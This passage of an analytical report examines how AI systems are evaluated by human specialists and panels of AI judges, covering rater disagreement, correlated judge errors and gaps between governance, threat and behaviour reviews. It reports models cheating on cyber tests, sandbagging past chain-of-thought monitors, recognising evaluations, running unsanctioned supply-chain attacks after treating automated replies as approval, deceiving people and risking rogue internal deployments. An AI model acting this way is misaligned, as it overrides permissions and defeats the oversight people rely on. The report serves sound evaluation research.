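Different briefs might help even where they don't change what people notice, because a reviewer who is solely responsible for the payment limit can't expect a colleague to check it. But the same reviewer may feel less responsible for anything outside the brief. On seeing an odd email from the agent, they could assume that the behaviour reviewer has already reported it. A clear brief could therefore increase effort on assigned hazards and reduce it on unassigned ones, which would leave coverage gaps where the brief writer had overlooked something.

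### When the same brief produces different reviews

Reviewers can also differ when they have the same brief. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists the same instructions for rating how language models respond to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 responses.

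The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their disagreements. Each then separately rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as the likelihood of harm, empathy, and whether the model was clear about its limits. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. All eight factors fell below 40%, which counts as poor on the usual scale for this statistic.

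The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the model was clear about its limits. One, who gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explained in a later interview that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a response a 4, the stricter one almost always gave it a 2.

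Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that each psychiatrist had a coherent approach to care. One mainly asked whether a response could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it would suit people from different cultures and circumstances. The researchers doubt that more training in the rating scale would resolve these differences, because at least one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible professional position.

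That seems right for some of the disagreement but too pessimistic for the rest. All three could probably give the same answer to "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?" They would still disagree about how much the answer matters, but the developer could tell disagreement about the response from disagreement about clinical priorities, which a single score for "boundaries" doesn't allow.

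Adding raters would make the average more reliable but wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Averaging all three psychiatrists raises the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. Reaching 0.75, the level usually called excellent, would take about nine psychiatrists like these by the standard formula for averaging raters, and about 32 for the factor on limits. The result would be a precise average of several standards that might not match anyone's view of good care.

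Disagreement was also high where an error could do the most damage. On responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, the ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The paper's abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, but its figures show very slightly more disagreement about reinforcing hallucinations.

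The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each rated every response only once. Without repeat ratings, there is no way to tell how often a psychiatrist would have scored the same response differently a second time, so some apparent differences in philosophy may be ordinary inconsistency. The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists could have given tidier explanations than the reasoning they had used.

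The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the two harm scales. It first describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later describes higher scores as meaning more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's scores averaged above 4.7 on both scales, so it isn't clear whether they considered the responses the most dangerous or the least.

The main lesson for AI evaluation is that two reviewers with the same job title may already be using different approaches. An outside psychiatrist could read the conversations from OpenAI's test of emotional dependence, find no policy breach that OpenAI had missed, and still reach the opposite verdict. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that developers keep ratings from different approaches separate. Separate ratings would at least prevent an average from hiding the dispute, although someone would still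 have to make a decision.

### How far do these results apply to AI systems?

The Lund experiment shows that giving similar people different roles for one exercise adds little. The students were in the fourth year of related degrees and received about four hours of teaching on the experiment, its methods and their roles. The testers of GPT-6 Astra differ much more from one another. A virologist at SecureBio and someone who attacks AI agents at Gray Swan have spent years learning different things, and neither could learn the other's job in an afternoon. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using real specialists, but better evidence against the cheaper practice of splitting one team of similar engineers into "governance", "threat" and "behaviour" reviewers and expecting the labels alone to help them find more.

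The NASA developers were professionals, but not always in the role they played. Most in the 1994 run were designers, so some had to act as testers or users with little experience of those roles. In 1995, the researchers assigned roles at random. Basili and colleagues think this mismatch made the perspectives look less useful than they would be to readers in familiar roles. That may be right, although developers with more experience in their role did no better.

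Dividing the work was also less likely to help in these experiments because the documents were only 16 to 31 pages long, short enough for one person to read in full, whereas nobody can check everything an AI agent might do. If three reviewers of the refund agent each explore whatever seems interesting, they may all spend the week on false courier pages. With separate briefs, they could examine different parts of the system and find more because they looked in more places. This may be the largest benefit of separate briefs in practice, but experiments in which everyone reads the same short document can't detect it.

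However, the experiments made it easy to tell what counted as a finding. Regnell and colleagues compared each student's list with an official list of defects and discarded whatever didn't match. Someone reviewing an AI system has no such list, and a specialist may be the only person able to judge whether a strange result is dangerous. Three specialists could find more hazards than three generalists and still produce a worse review if nobody else understood which of their findings mattered.

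An AI developer could test much of this on its own systems. It could plant 30 flaws in a test copy of the refund agent, some within one lens and some that arise only from a combination, and give the copy to several teams of three. Members of some teams would share one brief, while members of the others would each have a different one. To test whether sharing a part affects effort, the developer could tell half of the reviewers that they alone were checking their part, and the other half that two colleagues were checking it too.

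## Can AI judges with different roles replace separate specialists?

Nobody can read every conversation an AI agent has, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives instructions and a transcript, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran and judged 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for about $88 in model fees, or roughly four cents each, which is less than any team of specialists could charge.

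An ordinary AI judge reads the material once and answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards judges that can use tools to run code, search for documents or inspect a database, instead of relying on how plausible an answer sounds.

### How to build a panel

A panel can consist of one model with several role prompts (instructions such as "You are a compliance officer"), several models with the same prompt, or judges with different tools and evidence. You et al. describe two ways of organising the work. In one, the judges debate until they reach a consensus. ChatEval, an early example, had them argue as equals, and later researchers assigned each judge an explicit position so that it wouldn't just follow the majority. In the other, each judge specialises in one part of the assessment.

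Several published systems use roles:

- *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) has a rigorous, a lenient and a contrarian juror read the whole transcript and score each measure from 0 to 10. Consensus agents then work from these scores.
- Swarms, a supplier of software for AI agents, documents a council of six judges for qualities such as accuracy, harmlessness and conciseness. Another agent merges their findings into one report.
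- Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, have agents argue opposing sides of a safety question using external policy documents.

None of these uses governance, threat and behaviour roles. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) comes closest with GOVLLM, a system built to monitor compliance with European rules. One AI judge acts as a data protection officer and assesses privacy, while another acts as a security researcher and assesses prompt injection. The system also assesses manipulation, transparency and human oversight. Each judge scores its criterion from 0 to 1, and the system adds up the scores using preset weights.

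A weighted sum can hide a serious failure. If privacy and security count equally, a model that scores 1.0 on privacy and 0.3 on security gets 0.65 overall. Dussert therefore also sets a minimum for each criterion and excludes any model that falls below one. When judges disagree by more than a set amount, a human decides. But in normal operation each criterion has only one judge, so nobody would notice if that judge were wrong. Judges can disagree about a criterion only in a separate test mode, where every judge scores everything.

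The AI judge acting as GOVLLM's data protection officer also reads the same prompt and response as the other judges, and never sees a company's data protection records. A role prompt gives a judge a specialist's questions, but not the specialist's methods or evidence. Suitable tools and access could provide some of those.

### Can a judge be consistent and still be wrong?

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same case again, and correct if that verdict is right. Dussert points out that a judge that marks every response as compliant is perfectly consistent but useless.

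She tested four small models on 49 cases, each with four true-or-false questions about compliance. Mistral 7B matched the expected answers 51.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing, and its score stayed the same when the questions were reordered. The best model, Phi-4 mini, scored 69.1%, but one reordering lowered that by 11 points. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and nine or ten cases per criterion are too few to show which model suits which role.

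Im's study shows the same problem on a larger scale. It uses tau2-bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent talks to a customer and can change a company's database. Im scored the airline and retail conversations in four ways:

- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An AI judge reads the transcript without an answer key.
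- A second version of the judge also receives the company's policy.
- A simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, checks the moment of commitment, when the agent actually changes the database. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether one happened, and it uses no language model.

The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, and these made up nearly all the disagreements.

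Based on Im's counts, the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with itself 100% of the time and with native scoring 53.4% of the time. The real judge's 56.2% agreement with native scoring was therefore hardly better than the result of passing every conversation.

Native scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations and then settled their differences. They found 53 in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong in some way. In 11 of those, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy didn't allow it. They found 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything correctly.

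| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full transcript | 1 | 6 to 9, depending on set-up | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The rule's perfect score in the first column follows from how Im defined a forbidden change. Im counted a change as forbidden only if human labellers had marked the decision wrong and the task called for no change, and the rule flags every such change. In the second column, which is a fairer test, GPT-5.6 Sol caught more errors than the rule but also raised more false alarms. Most of the errors the rule missed were changes that the task called for but the agent got wrong.

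A shop could apply a similar rule to its refund agent, comparing every payment over $200 with the log of human approvals. This would take little computing power and would catch every missing approval, but it wouldn't detect an approved refund going to the wrong account.

The main judge also did badly at the task closest to a compliance officer's job. Im's four scoring methods did no better at judging whether the agent had followed the policy than always answering "compliant", which would have been right about 69% of the time. But the two human annotators initially agreed on only 65% of these cases, and on 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion. Their disagreement makes it hard to say how well a judge measures compliance.

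Government testers also found AI judges too lenient. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud in nine languages. Two models judged the agents' actions, and human annotators in the participating countries checked their verdicts. The judges disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases respectively. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

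The participants concluded that AI judges can give a rough indication but can't yet reliably replace human evaluators. The exercise took place in 2025 with unnamed models and a small dataset, so current models may do better. Im's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that they do, but also that their strictness depends heavily on the contents of the prompt.

### Does a role prompt change what a judge notices?

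Suppose a rigorous juror and a lenient juror come from the same model, and both rank 100 transcripts in the same order from worst to best. The rigorous juror fails the worst 40 and the lenient one fails the worst 10, so the lenient juror catches nothing that the rigorous one misses. They have the same blind spots and disagree about 30 transcripts only because they use different thresholds for failing a transcript, so their disagreement isn't evidence of diversity.

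Judges that looked for different things would rank the transcripts differently. A security analyst might rank a transcript with a suspicious web page near the top, while a behaviour analyst might rank it in the middle.

In Im's study, the closest test to making a judge a compliance officer was probably giving it the company's policy. This made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter and worse at telling good conversations from bad ones. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 96% of the wrong decisions, up from 64%, but also failed 73% of the fully correct conversations, up from 20%.

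Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They had five small models judge pairs of answers under two prompts, one to pick the better answer and the other to rate each answer before comparing them. If each prompt caused its own kinds of errors, judges with the same prompt should have shared more errors than judges with different prompts. There was no difference on the main dataset.

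In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked labels for online products. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families, where 0 means that one judge's errors give no clue to another's and 1 means that they always err together. A new prompt therefore added little compared with a new family. Hossain and colleagues did not find this pattern consistently. Judges from the same family shared more errors than others on one dataset and fewer on another.

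Neither study used roles such as "security analyst", which might change what a judge notices more than a new rating format does. A developer could test this on its own system by running one model on a set of planted flaws, several times with the same role and several times with different roles. If different roles miss the same flaws about as often as repeated runs of one role do, assigning different roles adds little beyond repeating the evaluation.

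The information an AI judge receives may matter more than its role. Im also tested an AI check that had to approve database changes before the agent made them. In one case, it rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the database result, but the check received only the first 800 characters, so no role prompt would have fixed the problem.

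### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 found that using models from several companies does less to produce independent opinions than one might expect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

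κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

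Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Better models are also more similar to the judges, which explains part of this correlation, but the effect remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

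*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

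A judge can overrate a weaker model when both would give the same wrong answer, because the judge marks that answer as correct. Models with different brand names may also have a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

In both studies, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this across 130 models, and harder questions didn't seem to explain it. But both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and answering those is quite different from judging whether an agent behaved safely.

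Newer research measures the judges' own errors. A common summary is the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly as judges are added if their errors are correlated. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can never be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges.

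In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge was more accurate than the panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

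Cases that are hard for everyone seem to account for only some of the misses that AI judges share. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Many of the questions the models got wrong were therefore not especially hard for people. This is a good reason to include a human reviewer, who may be no more accurate overall but will often miss different things.

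The problem also affects recent models. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on general questions about which of two answers is better, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, where the correlation was 0.60, they averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

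Weaker models made more independent mistakes. Errors by leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general questions. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety dataset and from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general one. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate, since the three models from different companies reached 93.3% on the general questions without any small models.

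### What can agreement and disagreement show?

In everyday use, the developer usually has no answer key and sees only whether the judges agree. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses logic alone to work out what the developer can infer from this. Two judges who disagree can't both be right, but if they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

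Suppose two judges label 100 transcripts as safe or unsafe and disagree about 30. One judge is wrong in each of those 30 cases, so the less accurate judge has made at least 15 errors. If they agree on all 100, each could have made anywhere from 0 to 100 errors.

Corrada-Emmanuel shows that the totals of judges' verdicts can be enough to reveal a problem. In one example, a group of human experts and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of answers and could choose the first answer, the second, or a tie. The humans called 10 ties and GPT-4 called 3. Whatever the correct answers were, at least one of the two must have been less than about 46% accurate on at least one of the three verdicts. A developer that required 50% accuracy on each verdict would know that at least one judge had fallen short, but not which one.

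This logic works only if a correct answer exists. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health conversations disagreed partly because they had different ideas of good care, and no calculation could show that one of them had made an error. The alarm also does not go off when judges share a blind spot, as language models often do.

Unanimous verdicts therefore need checking too. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. At the error rate of Kohli's judges, about nine in every 100 unanimous verdicts would be wrong, and a developer that sends only disagreements to human reviewers would miss all of them.

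*JuryProbe* (2026) offers a partial solution for factual claims. It estimates when a panel is likely to accept a false claim because its members share an error, and sends those cases to be checked against evidence. For the refund agent, the check could be as simple as looking up whether the bank had made the payment.

Disagreements between AI judges should also be examined, not just averaged. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), leading models disagreed most on the psychological measures that mattered most for safety. One model gave top marks to a response to a person who had the means of self-harm at hand, and averaging would have let that lenient mark raise the final score. The paper promotes its own specialised judge, which was corrected by one psychologist, so other experts need to confirm its claim that this judge is more faithful. Even without adopting a new model, a developer can have a specialist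 read any case in which at least one judge reports serious harm.

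## Which AI hazards fall between the three reviews?

Suppose three reviewers examine the refund agent and none makes a mistake. The threat reviewer finds that fraudsters can't get money out of it while its filters are on. The behaviour reviewer finds that it always asks before paying more than $200. The governance reviewer finds that a named manager must answer every such request. Then the manager goes on holiday, her email account automatically replies that staff should use their own judgement, and the agent treats this as approval.

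Each finding was correct, but the second was reassuring only if a person read the agent's requests, and the behaviour reviewer had no reason to check the manager's email settings. Correct findings can also mislead when a reader applies findings about one part of a company to all of it. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of these abstraction errors, which they call portfolio blindness, configuration drift, non-compositional safety and boundary mismatch.

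### Mistaking a part for the whole

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study identified three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

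Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could explain the rise as a single jump rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. By his account, they move the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But a threat reviewer who tested only Anthropic's products would have missed the company's most capable systems.

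Configuration drift makes a result go out of date even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues list many settings that can change the risk, including the system prompt, the filters, the agent's memory and the threshold at which monitoring raises an alarm. AISI reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing in a test also changes its measured capability. If the shop gives its refund agent a bigger computing budget to deal with long complaints, last month's capability results may be too low. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The auditor would need a reliable way of learning about such changes.

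Safety is non-compositional when safe parts don't make a safe whole. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can interact to cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, a shop's agent might claim compensation from a courier for every late parcel, while the courier's agent settles small claims at once and adds the cost to the shop's next bill. The shop would then be paying its own compensation, even though both agents were working as their owners intended.

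Boundary mismatch happens when a reviewer tests one well-defended route into a company's systems and the company has left another open. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. At the shop, 400 failed attacks through the customer chat would not show whether an attacker could get a payment password that an employee had saved in a shared folder.

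Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole, but they acknowledge that a standard method for combining the evidence into one picture of its risk still needs research. For now, a lead assessor has to work out case by case how the findings of one review depend on those of another.

### Behaviour that distorts capability scores

A threat reviewer who measures a dangerous capability assumes that the model is trying to do the task and is doing it in the intended way. Both are assumptions about behaviour. A model that sandbags scores below its real ability, and one that cheats may score above it.

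In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted to cheat at least some of the time (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it pursues the goal of a task by doing something that the instructions expressly forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of tests. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating.

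But simply removing those runs from the score would be a mistake, because a model that gets the answer by breaking into the scoring system has demonstrated a dangerous skill, even if the test was meant to measure a different one. A threat reviewer and a behaviour reviewer would both want to read the transcript of such a run.

When METR evaluated GPT-5, it dealt with this problem by using evidence from all three kinds of review to support one set of capability results (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR had an AI system examine GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

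This approach may work less well for newer models. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide its knowledge, the chain-of-thought monitor missed most of the deliberately wrong answers. METR's checklist also relied on the developer's answers.

A related problem is evaluation awareness, which AISI describes as models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour. One response is to make tests more realistic. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) described simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. In September, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting. The tests and models differed, so these results don't show that the simulation method has stopped working, but it would have to be tried on Astra.

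A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Let a be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, and suppose it never misbehaves in those runs. If it misbehaves in a share r of all test runs, its rate in the runs it takes for real is:

r / (1 − a)

Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Astra recognised half the runs as tests and falsified no labels in them, the rate in the other 5,000 was still only 0.34%. But if it recognised 99% of the 10,000 runs, all 17 cases came from the remaining 100, and the rate there was 17%. Apollo's figures for test awareness cover only awareness that Astra expressed in its reasoning, so the important unknown is how often it recognises a test without mentioning it.

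Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the section on alignment. The new version adds that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The same caution would apply to the card's capability scores if the model did worse on purpose in tests it recognised.

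### Results with the safeguards off

When threat reviewers test a model with its safeguards off, what the result means for the public depends on who can use the model in that state.

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network that AISI had built to be hard to attack, with no planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the result is strong evidence of what the model can do in that network.

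However, the network differed from a real one in several ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, there was no security team to respond, and one set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

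OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI added that the released model had stricter safeguards and that users needed further security vetting for broader access.

Both statements can be true without settling how dangerous the model is in practice. "The deployed version" may be several versions, with different safeguards for the public, vetted security firms and OpenAI's own staff. A governance reviewer could list who can run each version, who approves exceptions, and whether the settings in use match the policy. A threat reviewer could then test the versions people actually have. Without that list, readers may assume that everyone has the unprotected model or that nobody does.

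A capability can also matter to more than one kind of reviewer. In its account of preparing to release Astra, OpenAI says it must guard against severe cyber harm both from malicious people using the model and from the model taking unauthorised action itself. Vetting customers helps with the first problem but does little about an agent already working inside the company.

### Tendencies, permissions and monitoring

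On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation which found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%.

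The classifiers designed to block such activity were off. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have known it was in a simulation. AISI's earlier work, reported in Astra's system card, had found malicious actions in 12% of runs. AISI describes the September study as a new evaluation, so its higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become worse.

AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

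A behaviour reviewer could reasonably count it as an improvement when an AI system starts asking for permission. But asking does little good if nobody reads the request, and whether anybody does depends on the organisation.

OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in realistic browsing and office tasks Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Both findings may be right, because AISI's earlier simulation involved a difficult challenge, whereas much office work is routine. For a shop that processes refunds, OpenAI's result is probably more relevant on an ordinary day, but relying on it for the hardest disputes would be risky.

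Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 jobs a day and exceeds its task in 1% of them. It has broad permissions, such as the ability to edit accounts, in 10% of jobs, and monitoring misses 20% of harmful actions. If these rates are independent, the agent exceeds its task with broad permissions and goes unnoticed about 0.4 times a day (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2), or twice every five days.

Now suppose the shop grants broad permissions only for difficult disputes, and the agent exceeds its task only in those disputes. The three rates are unchanged, but all 20 of the day's cases now involve broad permissions, so four a day go unnoticed. The number could be higher if monitoring also worked worst on difficult disputes.

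The same mathematics applies when two similar reviewers miss the same hazards. A behaviour reviewer could measure the 1% correctly and a governance reviewer could find the other two rates, but multiplying the three would still give an answer ten times too low, so someone has to compare the jobs themselves.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's October 2026 estimate that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more capable models was eligible for monitoring. The remainder is more worrying if it consists of the tasks in which agents have the most freedom than if it consists of routine work.

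### How METR combined means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside an AI company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This question spans all three reviews. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

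METR organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). Means roughly corresponds to the capability part of a threat review, and motive to a behaviour review. Opportunity combines technical security with governance, because it depends on what the company lets agents do and who monitors them.

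METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- **Means:** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.
- **Motive:** When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
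- **Opportunity:** Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it had weaknesses.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The company could probably have found and stopped such a deployment if it had made this a priority. A report on motive alone might have alarmed readers, while one on only the agents' poor stealth might have reassured them.

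Combining the evidence also let METR use a finding about capability to judge a safeguard. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. That conclusion needs rechecking as models change. By September, AISI had found that Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol could. This weakens one of the reasons for METR's reassurance, although it doesn't show that Astra could plan a rogue deployment without writing anything down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

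METR gave little weight to benchmarks of what models tend to do or to demonstrations of bad behaviour in invented situations. It relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported privately. This reduces the problem of models recognising tests, but the evidence depends partly on what each company notices and is willing to share.

The exercise concerned agents inside AI companies, so it didn't assess how customers might misuse a model or become emotionally dependent on it. METR also excluded "indirect undermining of human control" from its scope. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

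As a result, the public can't tell which company had the weakest monitoring, although that company may well pose the greatest risk. METR gave each company a private report with more specific findings. The public report was designed to look at whole companies, but it draws its conclusion about four of them together. This can hide differences between them, just as a report on a single model can hide the rest of a company's systems.

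METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an exercise from August to October 2026, and proposes separate analyses of alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. The November study of Anthropic appears to have come from this exercise. It went much deeper than the spring report but examined only one company and one question. METR found that Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress in one year and that AI had caused most of the acceleration, and it found no sign of significant bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In the spring, by contrast, METR had said that no important redactions went unmentioned.

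In May, METR criticised Anthropic's own assessment of automated research, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November, humans still controlled Anthropic's research, but progress had roughly doubled. A reviewer who asked only whether AI could replace the researchers would have correctly answered no and missed the acceleration.

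Someone also has to compare the measurement with the company's policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That is a governance judgement that benchmark scores can't settle. The November study also did not update the spring's conclusion about rogue deployments, which METR had tentatively planned to revisit in late 2026.

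### Searching for dangerous combinations

METR chose its hazard in advance, whereas systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to search for combinations that nobody has thought of yet. Nancy Leveson developed STPA for complex systems such as aircraft. It treats an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen even when every component works as its designer intended.

An analyst could apply it to the refund agent in four steps:

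1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here, the loss is the shop's money, and the dangerous condition is that a payment over $200 goes out without a real approval.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands and the feedback. The manager approves payments, the payment system enforces the limit, and the staff directory supplies the list of managers.
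3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, someone might give it when they shouldn't, it might come at the wrong time, or it might last too long or stop too soon.
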